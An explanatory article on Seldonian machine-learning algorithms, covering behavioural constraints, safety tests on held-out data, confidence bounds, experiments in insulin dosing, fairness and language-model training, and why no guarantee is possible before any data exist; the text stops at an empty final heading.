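# Seldonian algorithms and the cold-start problem: guaranteeing safety before any data exist

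## What a Seldonian algorithm promises

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that limits the risk of returning a harmful model. Its user defines a kind of harm, sets a limit on it, and chooses a small probability of failure, such as 5%. The algorithm returns a new model only if a statistical test on the data shows, with the corresponding confidence, that the harm stays within the limit. If the test fails, the algorithm returns no model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, and described it more fully in a 2019 *Science* article, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

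A Seldonian algorithm's safety test needs data, and a system that has never acted in its setting has produced none. The cold-start problem is whether anything can guarantee the safety of such a system's first actions. This problem is easier to understand after seeing what the guarantee covers when data are plentiful.

### The standard approach

Most machine learning starts from a set Θ of possible solutions and an objective function f that scores each of them. A solution θ may be a line through a cloud of points, a classifier that sorts tumours into benign and malignant, or a policy, meaning a rule that chooses actions from what is observed. The algorithm searches for

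θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ ∈ Θ.

Nobody knows f(θ) exactly (it might be a predictor's true average error on future cases), so the algorithm estimates it from data.

Suppose the user also wants to rule out some behaviour. One option is to shrink Θ until only safe solutions remain, but this requires knowing which solutions are safe. If a neural network controls a robot, for example, the user cannot tell which network weights will lead the robot to injure someone. The other option is to subtract a penalty from f, but then somebody has to choose the penalty's coefficient λ.

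Thomas and colleagues show how hard that choice is with an invented hiring problem, in which a regression predicts applicants' aptitude, on a scale of roughly −3 to 3, from a résumé score. The applicants fall into two groups of equal size. Ordinary least squares on 1,000 applicants favoured one group by an average of 0.67 points, and the gap would stay the same even with infinite data. A penalty narrows the gap, but reducing it to an average of 0.1 took a λ of about 4.9, which the researchers could read off a plot only because they had far more data than a real user would. Even a well-chosen λ does not protect against an unlucky sample, because a solution can show no gap on a small data set and a large one on the next applicants.

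### Constraining the algorithm

The Seldonian framework puts the constraint on the algorithm and leaves the set of solutions alone. Let D be the batch, that is, all the data the algorithm receives before it returns anything. D is a random variable, because another month or another group of people would have yielded different data. An algorithm is a function a, and a(D) is the solution it returns for the batch D. The user supplies a function g that measures harm and is positive whenever a solution is unacceptable, together with a permitted failure probability δ. The pair (g, δ) is a behavioural constraint, and it requires

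Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

With n such constraints, the designer faces what Thomas and colleagues named the Seldonian optimisation problem:

arg max f(a), over all a ∈ 𝒜, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms under consideration and f scores whole algorithms. Each constraint holds with its own probability, so a user who needs two limits to hold together has to combine them into a single g. Finding the best algorithm in 𝒜 is usually intractable, so any algorithm that satisfies all the constraints counts as Seldonian, whatever its score on f. An algorithm that satisfies them only approximately, because it relies on a reasonable but false assumption such as normally distributed averages, is quasi-Seldonian.

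A Seldonian constraint requires that whatever solution the algorithm returns, after any search, be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The constraint is on the algorithm because a particular solution is either safe or not, so its probability of being safe is 1 or 0, and constraining it directly would require a list of the safe solutions. Nor is it enough to admit every solution that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ and then pick the best, because each unsafe solution has its own chance of being admitted. In the 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues put the probability of ending up with an unsafe solution at up to min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of solutions. With δ at 5% and only 20 candidate policies, that figure is already 1.

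This also shifts work from the user to the designer, who must show that the inequality holds for a whole class of possible definitions of g before anyone uses the algorithm. The user picks a g from that class and a value for δ, and doesn't need to know statistics or the value of g(θ) for any particular θ. The group's plain-language website, UMass' *AI Safety*, gives the example of a medical researcher who looks through blood sugar traces and marks the ones that dip too low. She has to recognise the harm, but the algorithm works out which software settings would cause it.

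A user may ask for something impossible, or for high confidence from very little data. The algorithm can therefore return No Solution Found (NSF), which is defined as acceptable by setting g(NSF) ≤ 0. Some problems might otherwise have no Seldonian algorithm, but with this output every problem has at least one, the algorithm that always returns NSF. That algorithm is safe but useless, so the designer has to choose an f that gives it a bad score.

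### Two probabilities in one guarantee

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and software called a bolus calculator can recommend the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high. Too much drives it down into hypoglycaemia, which can bring confusion, coma and death. Take a calculator whose policy maps what is known before a meal to a dose, and call a day harmful if the patient's blood sugar falls to 70 mg/dL or lower at any point. A doctor decides that at most 10% of days may be harmful, and accepts a 5% probability that the algorithm gets this wrong. Writing h(θ) for the share of harmful days under policy θ, her constraint is

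g(θ) = h(θ) − 0.10, with δ = 0.05.

The 10% and the 5% are easy to confuse. The 10% is a limit on the harm rate h(θ), which is a property of a policy. A policy that produces low blood sugar on 8% of days has g = −0.02 and is acceptable, while one that produces it on 13% of days has g = +0.03 and is not. Collecting more data can improve estimates of these values but doesn't change the values themselves.

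The 5% is a property of the algorithm. If the doctor collected 1,000 fresh batches in the same way and ran the algorithm on each, we would expect at most about 50 runs to return a policy whose harm rate exceeds 10%. The other runs would return either an acceptable policy or NSF. These repetitions are hypothetical, since the doctor has only one batch.

So the guarantee still holds if a patient has low blood sugar on 9% of days, month after month. δ also doesn't limit how harmful the returned policy can be when a run fails. The patient might then have low blood sugar on 11% of days or on 40%.

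Because NSF counts as acceptable, the 95% guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole and is not the chance that a returned policy is acceptable. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 runs end in NSF and that 50 of the 100 returned policies break the limit. The failure probability is 50 in 1,000, exactly the permitted 5%, yet half of the policies that doctors receive are unacceptable. The gap between the two probabilities is widest when the algorithm seldom returns a policy.

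Thomas and colleagues treat the randomness in the constraint as a common point of confusion and explain it with a tumour classifier. The classifier may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, which is the limit on the harm rate, and the user sets δ separately. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a paper on a neighbouring method, blurs this distinction by summarising the framework with the sample constraint "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%", where the 5% could be either number. The same paper contrasts Seldonian guarantees with guarantees on expected values. For the calculator, a guarantee on the expected value would keep the harm rate at or below 10% on average across the imagined runs, but some individual runs would exceed 10%. Bounds on expected values are tighter on average, though neither kind of guarantee is better in every respect.

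The doctor's constraint differs in one way from the insulin experiment in the *Science* article, where the limit is relative. There the researchers let H stand for one day's record and −r′(H) for how bad that day's low blood sugar was, and they set

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ].

The constraint function is positive when the new policy θ makes low blood sugar more prevalent than the initial policy θ₀ did. The researchers ran 200 trials on a simulated patient. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its objective penalised it. The Seldonian version (strictly, a quasi-Seldonian one) never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. This is a proof of principle in a simulator, and the researchers do not offer either algorithm for clinical use. For a system with no predecessor, the form of the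 constraint matters more than the result, because a relative limit can't be defined without a θ₀, while an absolute limit such as "at most 10% of days" still can.

### From advertising to a public toolkit

The framework grew out of digital marketing, where a worse policy for choosing advertisements loses clicks and perhaps customers. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) studied policies for sequences of decisions and tested their method partly on marketing data from a Fortune 20 company. The user picks a performance floor and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. If no policy passes, it returns No Solution Found. They called such algorithms "safe", or "semi-safe" when the algorithms relied on a false but reasonable assumption. Four years later, Thomas and colleagues described this work as a stepping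 stone with two gaps: it could constrain only drops in performance, and it dealt only with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with policies. The Seldonian framework filled those gaps by allowing a general g and extending to regression and classification.

Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. According to the researchers, Asimov's three laws of robotics failed to control machines because they did not account for probability, while the problem Seldon solved would likely have needed probabilistic constraints.

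In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues present two public Python libraries, one for training models under behavioural constraints and one for comparing the results with other methods, plus a graphical interface for writing the constraints. In their demonstration, a model must predict house prices with similar accuracy in two postal districts. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model that violated this requirement. The Seldonian algorithm never violated it, but returned no model until it had about 1,000 data points.

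Later work has extended the framework beyond its first examples. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), the solution is a language model and g depends on the expected harmfulness of its responses. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) covers settings in which several agents, possibly including humans, must reach their goals without harming one another.

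### What the framework leaves out

The Seldonian framework addresses cases in which the user knows what should not happen but has no effective way to specify this to the algorithm. It does not give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, and it does not prevent harms that the user never considered. Thomas and his co-authors state both limits in the preprint and again in *Science*.

The insulin experiment shows how much the algorithm's safety depends on the user's definition of harm. With a constraint on low blood sugar alone, the algorithm often increased the time the simulated patient spent with high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues correctly reply that nobody had instructed it to avoid this, but the need for that instruction is the weakness. When they reran the experiment with high blood sugar as the harm, the algorithm returned NSF on every trial. That was the right output,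 since they checked all 27 available alternatives and each one either broke the new constraint or lowered the objective.

A Seldonian algorithm also cannot guarantee safety with certainty. If it had to be certain of never causing harm, it could never return anything new, so the user sets δ above zero.

Thomas and colleagues also restrict the framework to the batch setting, in which the algorithm has all of its data from the start, and say they do so "for simplicity". In reinforcement learning, this means that some policy must already have been choosing actions, a condition that the documentation of the Seldonian Toolkit states explicitly. If the bolus calculator is given to a patient for whom no such data exist, the algorithm can only return NSF, as a short proof shows, but the patient still needs a dose before breakfast. NSF does no harm if an older policy can stay in force. If there is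 none, the researchers concede that the Seldonian formulation may not be viable. The cold start is the period in which a system must act although no observations of its behaviour in that setting exist. The 2015 paper uses the phrase once, in passing, for the milder case of having few records. "Seldonian cold start" is not the name of an established line of research, and the proposals for getting through this period come from several fields, where most were developed to solve other problems.

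## Running the safety test on a batch of data

Once a system has produced records, a Seldonian algorithm can test a policy against the doctor's constraint. It splits the batch in two, using one part to choose a promising policy and the other to estimate how harmful that policy could plausibly be. If this pessimistic estimate is within her 10% limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns NSF. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from Thomas's group at UMass, describes this as only one possible Seldonian algorithm, though many published ones follow the same plan.

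### Scoring harm one record at a time

Nobody knows g(θ), the true harm of a policy measured against the limit, but the user can give each record a score ĝ whose expected value is g(θ). For the bolus calculator, the doctor labels each harmful day 1 and every other day 0, and the score is the label minus 0.10. UMass' *Advanced Topics* points out that labelling is especially simple in reinforcement learning because the user only has to judge outcomes that actually occurred.

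A label of 0 or 1 treats a brief dip in blood glucose to 69 mg/dL and a coma alike. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes treatment grades the harm instead. Every three minutes, its simulated patient receives a penalty that grows with the fifth power of the distance below the target of 108 mg/dL, and the day's reward is the average penalty, written as a negative number. A reading of 50 counts about eight times as much as a reading of 70, and a reading of 100 hardly counts at all. This is probably closer to what a doctor cares about, but it makes an absolute limit hard to choose, because few doctors could say what a patient would notice if the average reward were −6 rather than −5.4. The example uses −5.4 as the minimum because that is the average reward for the starting policies.

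Fairness constraints raise a different difficulty, because a single record cannot show a gap between two groups. Stephen Giguere, one of the *Science* authors, proposed letting the user type a formula using quantities that can be estimated from data, such as the error rate for men and the error rate for women. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each quantity and uses the formula to combine them into an interval for the result. Suppose the men's error rate lies between 10% and 14% and the women's between 8% and 13%. The difference then lies between −3 and 6 percentage points, so the gap is at most 6 points. If the user allows a gap of at most 5 points, the upper bound on g is positive and the test fails. The intervals must all hold at once, so each gets only a share of δ and is wider than it would be alone.

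### Keeping the safety data out of the search

The algorithm next divides the batch D into candidate data D₁ and safety data D₂. In the regression algorithm of the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the records in D₁ and 80% in D₂. The search for a solution may use D₁ without limit but must not use D₂.

An unsafe policy is more likely to pass the safety test if the algorithm tests it on the same data used to choose it. Suppose that 100 candidate policies all have a harm rate of 11%, slightly too high, and that the algorithm has a separate 500 days of records for each. Any one of them would pass the test (the t-test given below) by luck about 1% of the time. But if the algorithm picks the policy with the fewest harmful days and tests it on those same days, that policy will pass about two times in three. On fresh days, it would pass only about 1% of the time.

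A confidence bound holds for a solution that somebody fixed before looking at the data. The candidate θ_c depends only on D₁, so as far as D₂ is concerned it is fixed. Let U be the upper bound on g(θ_c) that the algorithm computes from D₂, with

Pr(g(θ_c) > U) ≤ δ.

The guarantee then follows in a few lines, which *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, the supplement to a 2019 paper on fair decision-making, sets out in full. Suppose the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution. It did not return NSF, so the candidate passed the test and U ≤ 0. But the candidate is unacceptable, so g(θ_c) > 0, and therefore g(θ_c) > U. In other words, the algorithm can return an unacceptable solution only when the bound has failed, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. Hence

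Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ Pr(g(θ_c) > U) ≤ δ.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the algorithm found θ_c, so it would be the same if the candidate came from a neural network, an expert's guess or a random number generator. The argument does rule out adjusting the search after an NSF and running the test again on the same safety data. After NSF, UMass requires entirely new safety data, unless the designer uses methods built for repeated testing.

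Nobody has a general rule for how to divide the data between D₁ and D₂. If D₁ is too small, the search picks a poor candidate, and if D₂ is too small, the bound is too loose for even a good candidate to pass. UMass lists this as an open problem. The algorithm in the supplement just mentioned used 40% of the data for the search and 60% for the test.

### Choosing a candidate that should pass

A candidate that merely scores best on the objective f will often fail the test, and then the whole batch has gone on an NSF. So the algorithm looks for the best-scoring solution among those it expects to pass. It makes this prediction by computing the test's own bound from the candidate data, with the number of safety records |D₂| in place of the number of candidate records:

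μ̂(D₁) + 2 · (σ̂(D₁)/√|D₂|) · t ≤ 0.

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores ĝ, and t is a constant of about 1.65 when δ is 5% and the safety set is large. The real test has no factor of 2, which UMass calls "a hack". A search through many solutions tends to find one that looks better on the candidate data than it is, and doubling the width partly corrects for this.

Suppose the calculator has a batch of 625 days, split into 125 candidate days and 500 safety days. A policy with 7 harmful days among the 125 has a predicted bound of about 9.0% and remains eligible, while 8 harmful days would raise the bound to just over 10% and rule the policy out. Thomas and colleagues give every solution that is predicted to fail a worse score than any passing solution could get, and the score worsens the further the prediction exceeds the limit. The search can then move towards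 acceptable solutions even if it starts among bad ones.

Doubling the width doesn't always prevent overfitting. In the diabetes tutorial, the algorithm chose a range of calculator settings, drawn as a box inside the physician's initial range, and it kept shrinking the box until only a few days of data fell inside. The Seldonian Toolkit developers tried penalising small boxes, which did not fully work, and eventually fixed the box at a third of the original area. This kind of overfitting does not break the guarantee, since a candidate must still pass the safety test before it is used on a patient. But it makes the algorithm less useful, because overfitted candidates tend to fail the test.

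### Two bounds and what they assume

The safety test itself is a single calculation. Let Z₁, …, Z_m be the scores of the m safety records and Z̄ their mean. Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

Z̄ + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where b is the width of the range in which every score must lie. The bound needs independent records and a known range, and beyond that it holds for any distribution and any number of records. An algorithm that uses it can be Seldonian in the strict sense.

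Student's t-test gives

Z̄ + (σ̂/√m) · t₁₋δ,ₘ₋₁,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the scores and t₁₋δ,ₘ₋₁ is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This bound uses the observed spread of the scores, which is often much smaller than the range b allows. In exchange, it assumes that the mean Z̄ has a normal distribution. For large m this is roughly true, by the central limit theorem, but for small m it can be badly wrong. An algorithm that relies on it is quasi-Seldonian.

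For the calculator, b is 1. The simplest approach is to bound the harm rate and compare the result with 10%, which is equivalent to bounding g and comparing it with zero. Suppose 6% of the safety days were harmful. The table gives the upper bounds for δ = 5%, along with an exact binomial bound, which works only for yes-or-no labels but doesn't assume normality.

| Safety days | Hoeffding | t-test | Exact binomial |
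|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2% | 9.96% | 11.5% |
| 500 | 11.5% | 7.8% | 8.05% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 7.2% | 7.4% |

With 500 safety days, the Hoeffding version returns NSF, even though the observed rate is well under the limit. It barely passes with 1,000, which requires a batch of 1,250 days if 80% of the data is used for the safety test. Collecting that much data from one patient would take more than three years. The t-test passes easily with 500 safety days.

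Hoeffding's bound is much more cautious than the doctor required. A policy with a true harm rate just above 10% would pass the 1,000-day test in roughly one of 100,000 batches, although she allowed one in 20. The t-test is not cautious enough when the batch is small. At 100 days it accepts a policy with 6 harmful days, and a policy with a true rate just above 10% has 6 or fewer about 12% of the time, more than twice the permitted failure probability. At 500 days the failure probability falls to about 5.5%, so the approximation is quite good.

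Thomas and colleagues defend the t-test because it is common in the sciences, including high-risk medical research, and because strict bounds may require an impractical amount of data. They also insist that designers state the false assumption. A designer should not call such an algorithm Seldonian provided that people use it only where the averages are normally distributed, because in real problems the averages will be only approximately normal. This seems right. For the doctor's constraint, though, there is little reason to use the t-test. With 500 days of data, the exact binomial bound is about 0.3 percentage points looser, and it avoids the normality assumption, which does the most damage in small batches.

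The three bounds are valid only if the records are independent and the future resembles the past. Seven harmful days caused by one bout of flu, for example, carry less information than seven unrelated ones. The example also treats the safety days as if the candidate had chosen the doses, when in reality another policy did. The algorithm therefore has to reweight the records, usually by a technique called importance sampling, which tends to make the bound looser.

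### The 2019 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on regression, classification and reinforcement learning. For regression, they used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict grade averages over the first three semesters at university from scores on nine entrance exams. Their g was the gap between the average prediction errors for men and women, minus 0.05. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overpredicted the men's grades and underpredicted the women's. Two versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, both using the t-test, kept the expected gap within 0.05 with approximately 95% probability.

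One of the two versions also subtracts a penalty for any remaining gap, because the plain version tends to settle just inside the limit when it has plenty of data. The constraint doesn't reward going further. A doctor who sets a limit of 10% may well receive a calculator that produces low blood sugar on 9.9% of days, if that improves its score on everything else.

In the classification experiment, the researchers predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 and imposed five definitions of fairness in turn. Equal opportunity, for example, requires the classifier to miss students above 3.0 equally often in both groups. Over 250 trials with δ at 5%, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions, and they lost little accuracy. Two established fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least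 one definition. Part of the difference is that the established methods always returned a classifier, however little data they had, while the Seldonian ones returned none until they had enough.

In the insulin experiment, the Seldonian algorithm had no failures in 200 trials. By the exact binomial bound, its failure probability is therefore below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, well below a δ of 5%. This result applies only to one simulated patient. The comparison algorithm estimated how every policy would perform and returned the one with the best estimate, without testing whether that estimate was reliable.

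One to five months of data were enough there, far less than the three years in the calculator example. The approximate bound explains some of the difference. The graded measure of harm and the relative limit may also have helped, and the better policies may have been much better. The figure of one to five months does not apply to a doctor with a fixed 10% limit.

### Loans, tutoring and language models

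*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) applies the test to contextual bandits, problems in which software makes one decision per case and learns only how that decision turned out. A bank, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approved the loan. The paper's algorithm, RobinHood, lets the user write fairness constraints in Giguere's formula language. In tests on a tutoring system with real users, German credit data and data about criminal reoffending, it produced fair policies that performed competitively with those of other bandit algorithms.

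The supplement adds a result that Hoeffding's bound alone does not give. If some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, then under fairly mild conditions the probability that RobinHood returns a solution rather than NSF approaches 1 as the data grow. RobinHood's practical weakness is its search, which treats the objective as a black box and tries out solutions to see how they score. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) says this makes RobinHood hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data sets.

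Language models have far more parameters than any bandit policy, and training one takes a more efficient search. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* supplies one, in a method called HC-RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. HC-RLHF uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harm. It trains a reward model on the former and a cost model C on the latter, and defines

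g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a prompt, y is the response that language model θ writes to it, and τ is the average cost that the user tolerates.

The batch consists of prompts. During training, the language model maximises reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of cost, the mean plus an inflated multiple of the standard deviation, within a limit. The developer then runs a t-test on the finished model using prompts held out from training. The model can answer these prompts itself, so the developer does not have to infer its behaviour from a different model's records, as the doctor must with her calculator. If the test fails, the developer can go back to the base model.

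The researchers trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also constrains average cost but runs no safety test. Where both methods produced safe responses, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF response higher in 70% of cases for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. When GPT-4 judged Llama's responses to 100 new prompts, HC-RLHF won by a smaller margin, with 55% wins and 30% losses on helpfulness, and 46% wins and 29% losses on harmlessness.

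The first experiment checked the guarantee by running the smallest model through 30 trials, with δ at 10% and 1,000 training records. No trial returned an unsafe model, but 30 trials barely support the claim, since the exact binomial bound still allows a failure probability of up to 9.5%. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the test never rejected one, and the pessimistic training alone may have kept the models safe. A second experiment tightened τ in steps from 0 to −12, with a single run at each value. Both methods met the limit down to −7, but only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12.

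The larger worry is that g is the average output of a cost model, and the guarantee covers that average even if the model's scores don't reflect actual harm. The average can also be low when a few responses are very harmful, if most are harmless. The zero point is uncertain too. The cost model is trained on pairs of responses, and its loss depends only on the difference between their costs, so adding the same number to every cost would leave the loss unchanged. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but the researchers left these terms out. They use τ = 0 as the line between harmful and harmless responses, but without those terms it is not obviously the right one.

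They acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use. Users who rephrase a request to get round a refusal break that assumption. The test uses the same mathematics as it does for the calculator, but the cost model's scores can't be checked the way a doctor can check a blood sugar reading against the patient.

### Unfamiliar teammates

Zorzi and colleagues apply the framework to a robot or program that has to work alongside others it has never coordinated with, for instance in a warehouse. They start from recorded episodes, a short list of ready-made candidate policies and a list of policies the teammates might be following. Their algorithm tests every candidate, rather than nominating just one, and returns the best one that passes.

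Testing ℓ policies gives an unsafe one up to ℓ chances to pass by luck, so the method runs each test with a failure probability of δ/ℓ. With four candidates and a δ of 5%, each test gets 1.25%. The margin in Hoeffding's bound grows by only about a fifth, because it depends on the logarithm of 1/δ. The method still splits the data, using one part to estimate how the environment and the teammates behave and the other to estimate how each candidate would perform.

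In three simulated games, they compared the t-test with an empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the observed spread but does not require normality. In the simplest game, where three agents must choose the same action to advance, an algorithm without a safety test returned an unacceptable policy in 10% to 25% of cases, and theirs never did. In a two-player version of blackjack, their algorithm needed about 5,000 recorded games before it regularly returned policies. With very few games, the t-test version occasionally returned an unacceptable policy, while the Bernstein version did not. This small result matches the failure that the calculator arithmetic predicts for the t-test in small batches. In the largest game, a foraging task with over 31,000 combinations of state and action, the t-test version returned an acceptable policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes.

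These conditions were favorable because the researchers set the limits by hand so that only some candidates were acceptable, and the teammates kept to the same policies throughout. The estimates would be invalid if a human teammate changed his habits in response to changes in the robot's behavior.

### Testing without a split

Splitting the batch is wasteful, because the search and the test each use only part of the data. It is also unstable when the differences between policies are small compared with the noise, since a policy that looks safe in one part of the batch may not look safe in the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use the whole batch for both the search and the test.

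They borrow an idea from differential privacy, a field concerned with publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person. Reusing data is dangerous because a search can latch on to quirks of particular records. If changing any single record could hardly change the outcome of the search, it cannot have latched on very much. Formally, a randomised search is ε-stable if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. For such a search, a test on all n records keeps its guarantee as long as it runs at a stricter failure probability,

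δ′ = (δ − s) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/s)/2)),

where s can be any number between 0 and δ.

The method achieves stability by adding noise. For each policy on a long list, the algorithm computes a lower bound on the margin by which the policy meets its limits, adds a random number, and compares the sum with a random threshold. Policies that clear the threshold go on a shortlist. The algorithm then computes new bounds for the shortlist from the entire batch, without noise, and returns the policy with the best estimated performance among those that pass. If none passes, it keeps the existing policy. In the experiments, δ was 10% and ε was 0.1/√n, which makes δ′ roughly 8%. Testing a list of 2,949 policies one by one would mean dividing the 10% by 2,949.

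Cho and colleagues used a list of that length in their main experiment, on text messages from a large technology company. The aim was to keep more users without raising the cost of messages by more than half. With 12,000 observations and bounds valid for any sample size, their method found an acceptable improvement in 99% of simulations. The best of the other methods, which either split the data or corrected for the number of policies, found one in 34%.

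The same experiment shows the difference, described earlier, between the chance that a procedure fails and the chance that a returned policy is bad. One splitting method used 75% of the data for the search and an approximate bound for the test. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke a limit, although δ was 10%. The 44% figure excludes runs that returned no new policy.

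SNPL suits noisy data and long lists of policies. On synthetic data with clearer differences between policies, it found an improvement in only about 20% of simulations, while correcting for the number of policies found one in 54% to 63%. Splitting the data also did well when most of it went to the test. With 2,500 policies, splitting found an improvement 51% of the time when 25% of the data went to the search, 40% when half did, and 21% when 75% did. For a doctor choosing among a few calculator settings with clearly different effects, an ordinary split with a small share for the search looks like the better choice.

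## Why the test cannot pass without data

In the examples so far, the doctor had at least 100 safety days. Suppose she has only a handful, and none of them was harmful. That is the best result a small batch can give, so this case shows the minimum amount of data needed to pass the safety test.

### Counting harm-free days

If a policy's harm rate is p and the days are independent, the policy produces n harm-free days in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that causes low blood sugar on 40% of days has five clean days in a row about 8% of the time, which is too often for a test with δ = 5% to rule that rate out. At a harm rate of 50% the figure is about 3%, so the test can rule that rate out. The upper bound u is the harm rate at which the probability equals δ:

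(1 − u)ⁿ = δ, so u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the exact binomial bound used earlier, applied to the case of no harmful days. With δ at 5%, the bound is 95% after one clean day, 45% after five, 26% after ten and 14% after 20. It first drops below the doctor's 10% limit after 29 clean days.

Stricter limits require more trials. The table shows how many harm-free trials are needed to bring each bound down to the limit, again for δ = 5%.

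| Limit on the harm rate | Exact bound | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

For a small limit L, the exact bound requires roughly ln(1/δ)/L trials, or 3/L at δ = 5%. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/δ)/(2L²), so a limit ten times stricter takes a hundred times as many trials. Raising the confidence adds far fewer trials than tightening the limit. If the doctor kept her 10% limit and lowered δ from 5% to 1%, the exact bound would require 44 clean days instead of 29.

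When no day is harmful, all the scores are equal, so their standard deviation is zero and the t-test's upper bound on the harm rate is 0%. The test therefore passes after two days without harm. A policy with a harm rate just above 10% has two such days in a row about 81% of the time, so the test wrongly passes it with that probability, although the doctor allowed only 5%. A designer who uses the t-test needs another rule for very small batches.

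Even 29 days is optimistic, because an acceptable policy will often have a harmful day in that time. A policy with a harm rate of 5%, half the limit, has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 days without a harmful day. The doctor can plan a longer test that allows one harmful day if it lasts 46 days, or two if it lasts 61, provided that she fixes the length beforehand. The same policy would pass the 61-day test about 41% of the time.

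No other valid bound can reduce the requirement below 29 clean days. If an algorithm always returns the policy after n clean days, it does so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the policy's harm rate. This probability must be at most 5% for harm rates just above 10%, but with 28 clean days it is still 5.2%. With no data (n = 0), it is 1 for every p below 100%. The equation for u then has no solution, so the algorithm cannot rule out any harm rate, and the only valid bound it can compute is 100%.

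### The empty batch

This argument extends beyond clean days and yes-or-no labels. Call a complete account of how the patient would respond to every dose a world, and let 𝒲 be the set of worlds that nobody has ruled out. The harm of a policy depends on the world, so write it as g_w(θ). Since the algorithm doesn't know which world is the real one, its guarantee has to hold in all of them:

Pr(g_w(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for every w in 𝒲.

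If the batch is empty, D is the same in every world, so an algorithm that makes no random choices returns the same policy in every world. The probability on the left is then 1 in worlds where that policy is acceptable and 0 in worlds where it is not. The guarantee therefore holds only if the policy is acceptable in every world in 𝒲.

Without data, the test cannot pass at any δ below 1. δ allows for batches that are misleading by chance, but an empty batch is always the same, so chance plays no part in it. A doctor who raised δ from 5% to 50% would still have no guarantee for her first patient.

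Suppose the calculator's factory settings suit most adults but would give an unusually sensitive patient low blood sugar on 30% of days. Without data, the algorithm has to treat both kinds of patient alike. If it returns the factory settings, it breaks the 10% limit for every sensitive patient. The doctor may reasonably reply that such patients are rare, but that relies on a prior over patients, so the resulting guarantee is about patients on average rather than whichever patient she is treating.

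Choosing a policy at random helps only in special cases. The framework allows random choices by counting random numbers as part of D, so an algorithm with no records can still draw its policy from a distribution. The guarantee then holds if, in every world in 𝒲, the draw is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. If exactly one of 20 policies is unacceptable and nobody knows which, drawing one at random meets the 5% requirement without any data. If two of the 20 could be unacceptable, the failure probability may be 10%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The random draw therefore relies on knowing beforehand that at most one policy is unacceptable.

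An algorithm with no data could also exploit a loophole by returning an arbitrary policy 5% of the time and NSF the other 95%. Because NSF counts as acceptable, this algorithm would satisfy the constraint even if every policy it gave a doctor were lethal.

A useful guarantee at time zero therefore has to come from assumptions that shrink 𝒲. For example, suppose the doctor knows that this patient would have low blood sugar on at most 10% of days without mealtime insulin. This rules out the worlds in which exercise or long-acting insulin causes low blood sugar more often than that. A policy of recommending no mealtime insulin is then acceptable in every remaining world, and the algorithm can return it immediately. However, this policy leaves the patient with high blood sugar after meals, and if the doctor adds a limit on that, there may be no policy left that she knows to be safe.

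In their supplement, Thomas and colleagues review some older methods that rely on assumptions of this kind. Robust optimisation looks for a solution that does reasonably well in every environment on a list. Ambiguous chance-constrained programs require a limit to hold for every probability distribution in a known set, which is close to the condition on 𝒲 above. Thomas and colleagues object that such methods require too much of the user, and that most of the robust algorithms perform poorly unless the user can name a small set of environments that probably contains the real one. This is a good reason to prefer a safety test when data are available, but without data a guarantee can rest only on assumptions.

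A doctor is free to exclude absurd worlds from 𝒲 if including them seems to make the argument too strict. But the exclusion is then an assumption that somebody has to state and defend, and there are no observations of the new system yet to support it.

### What NSF leaves open

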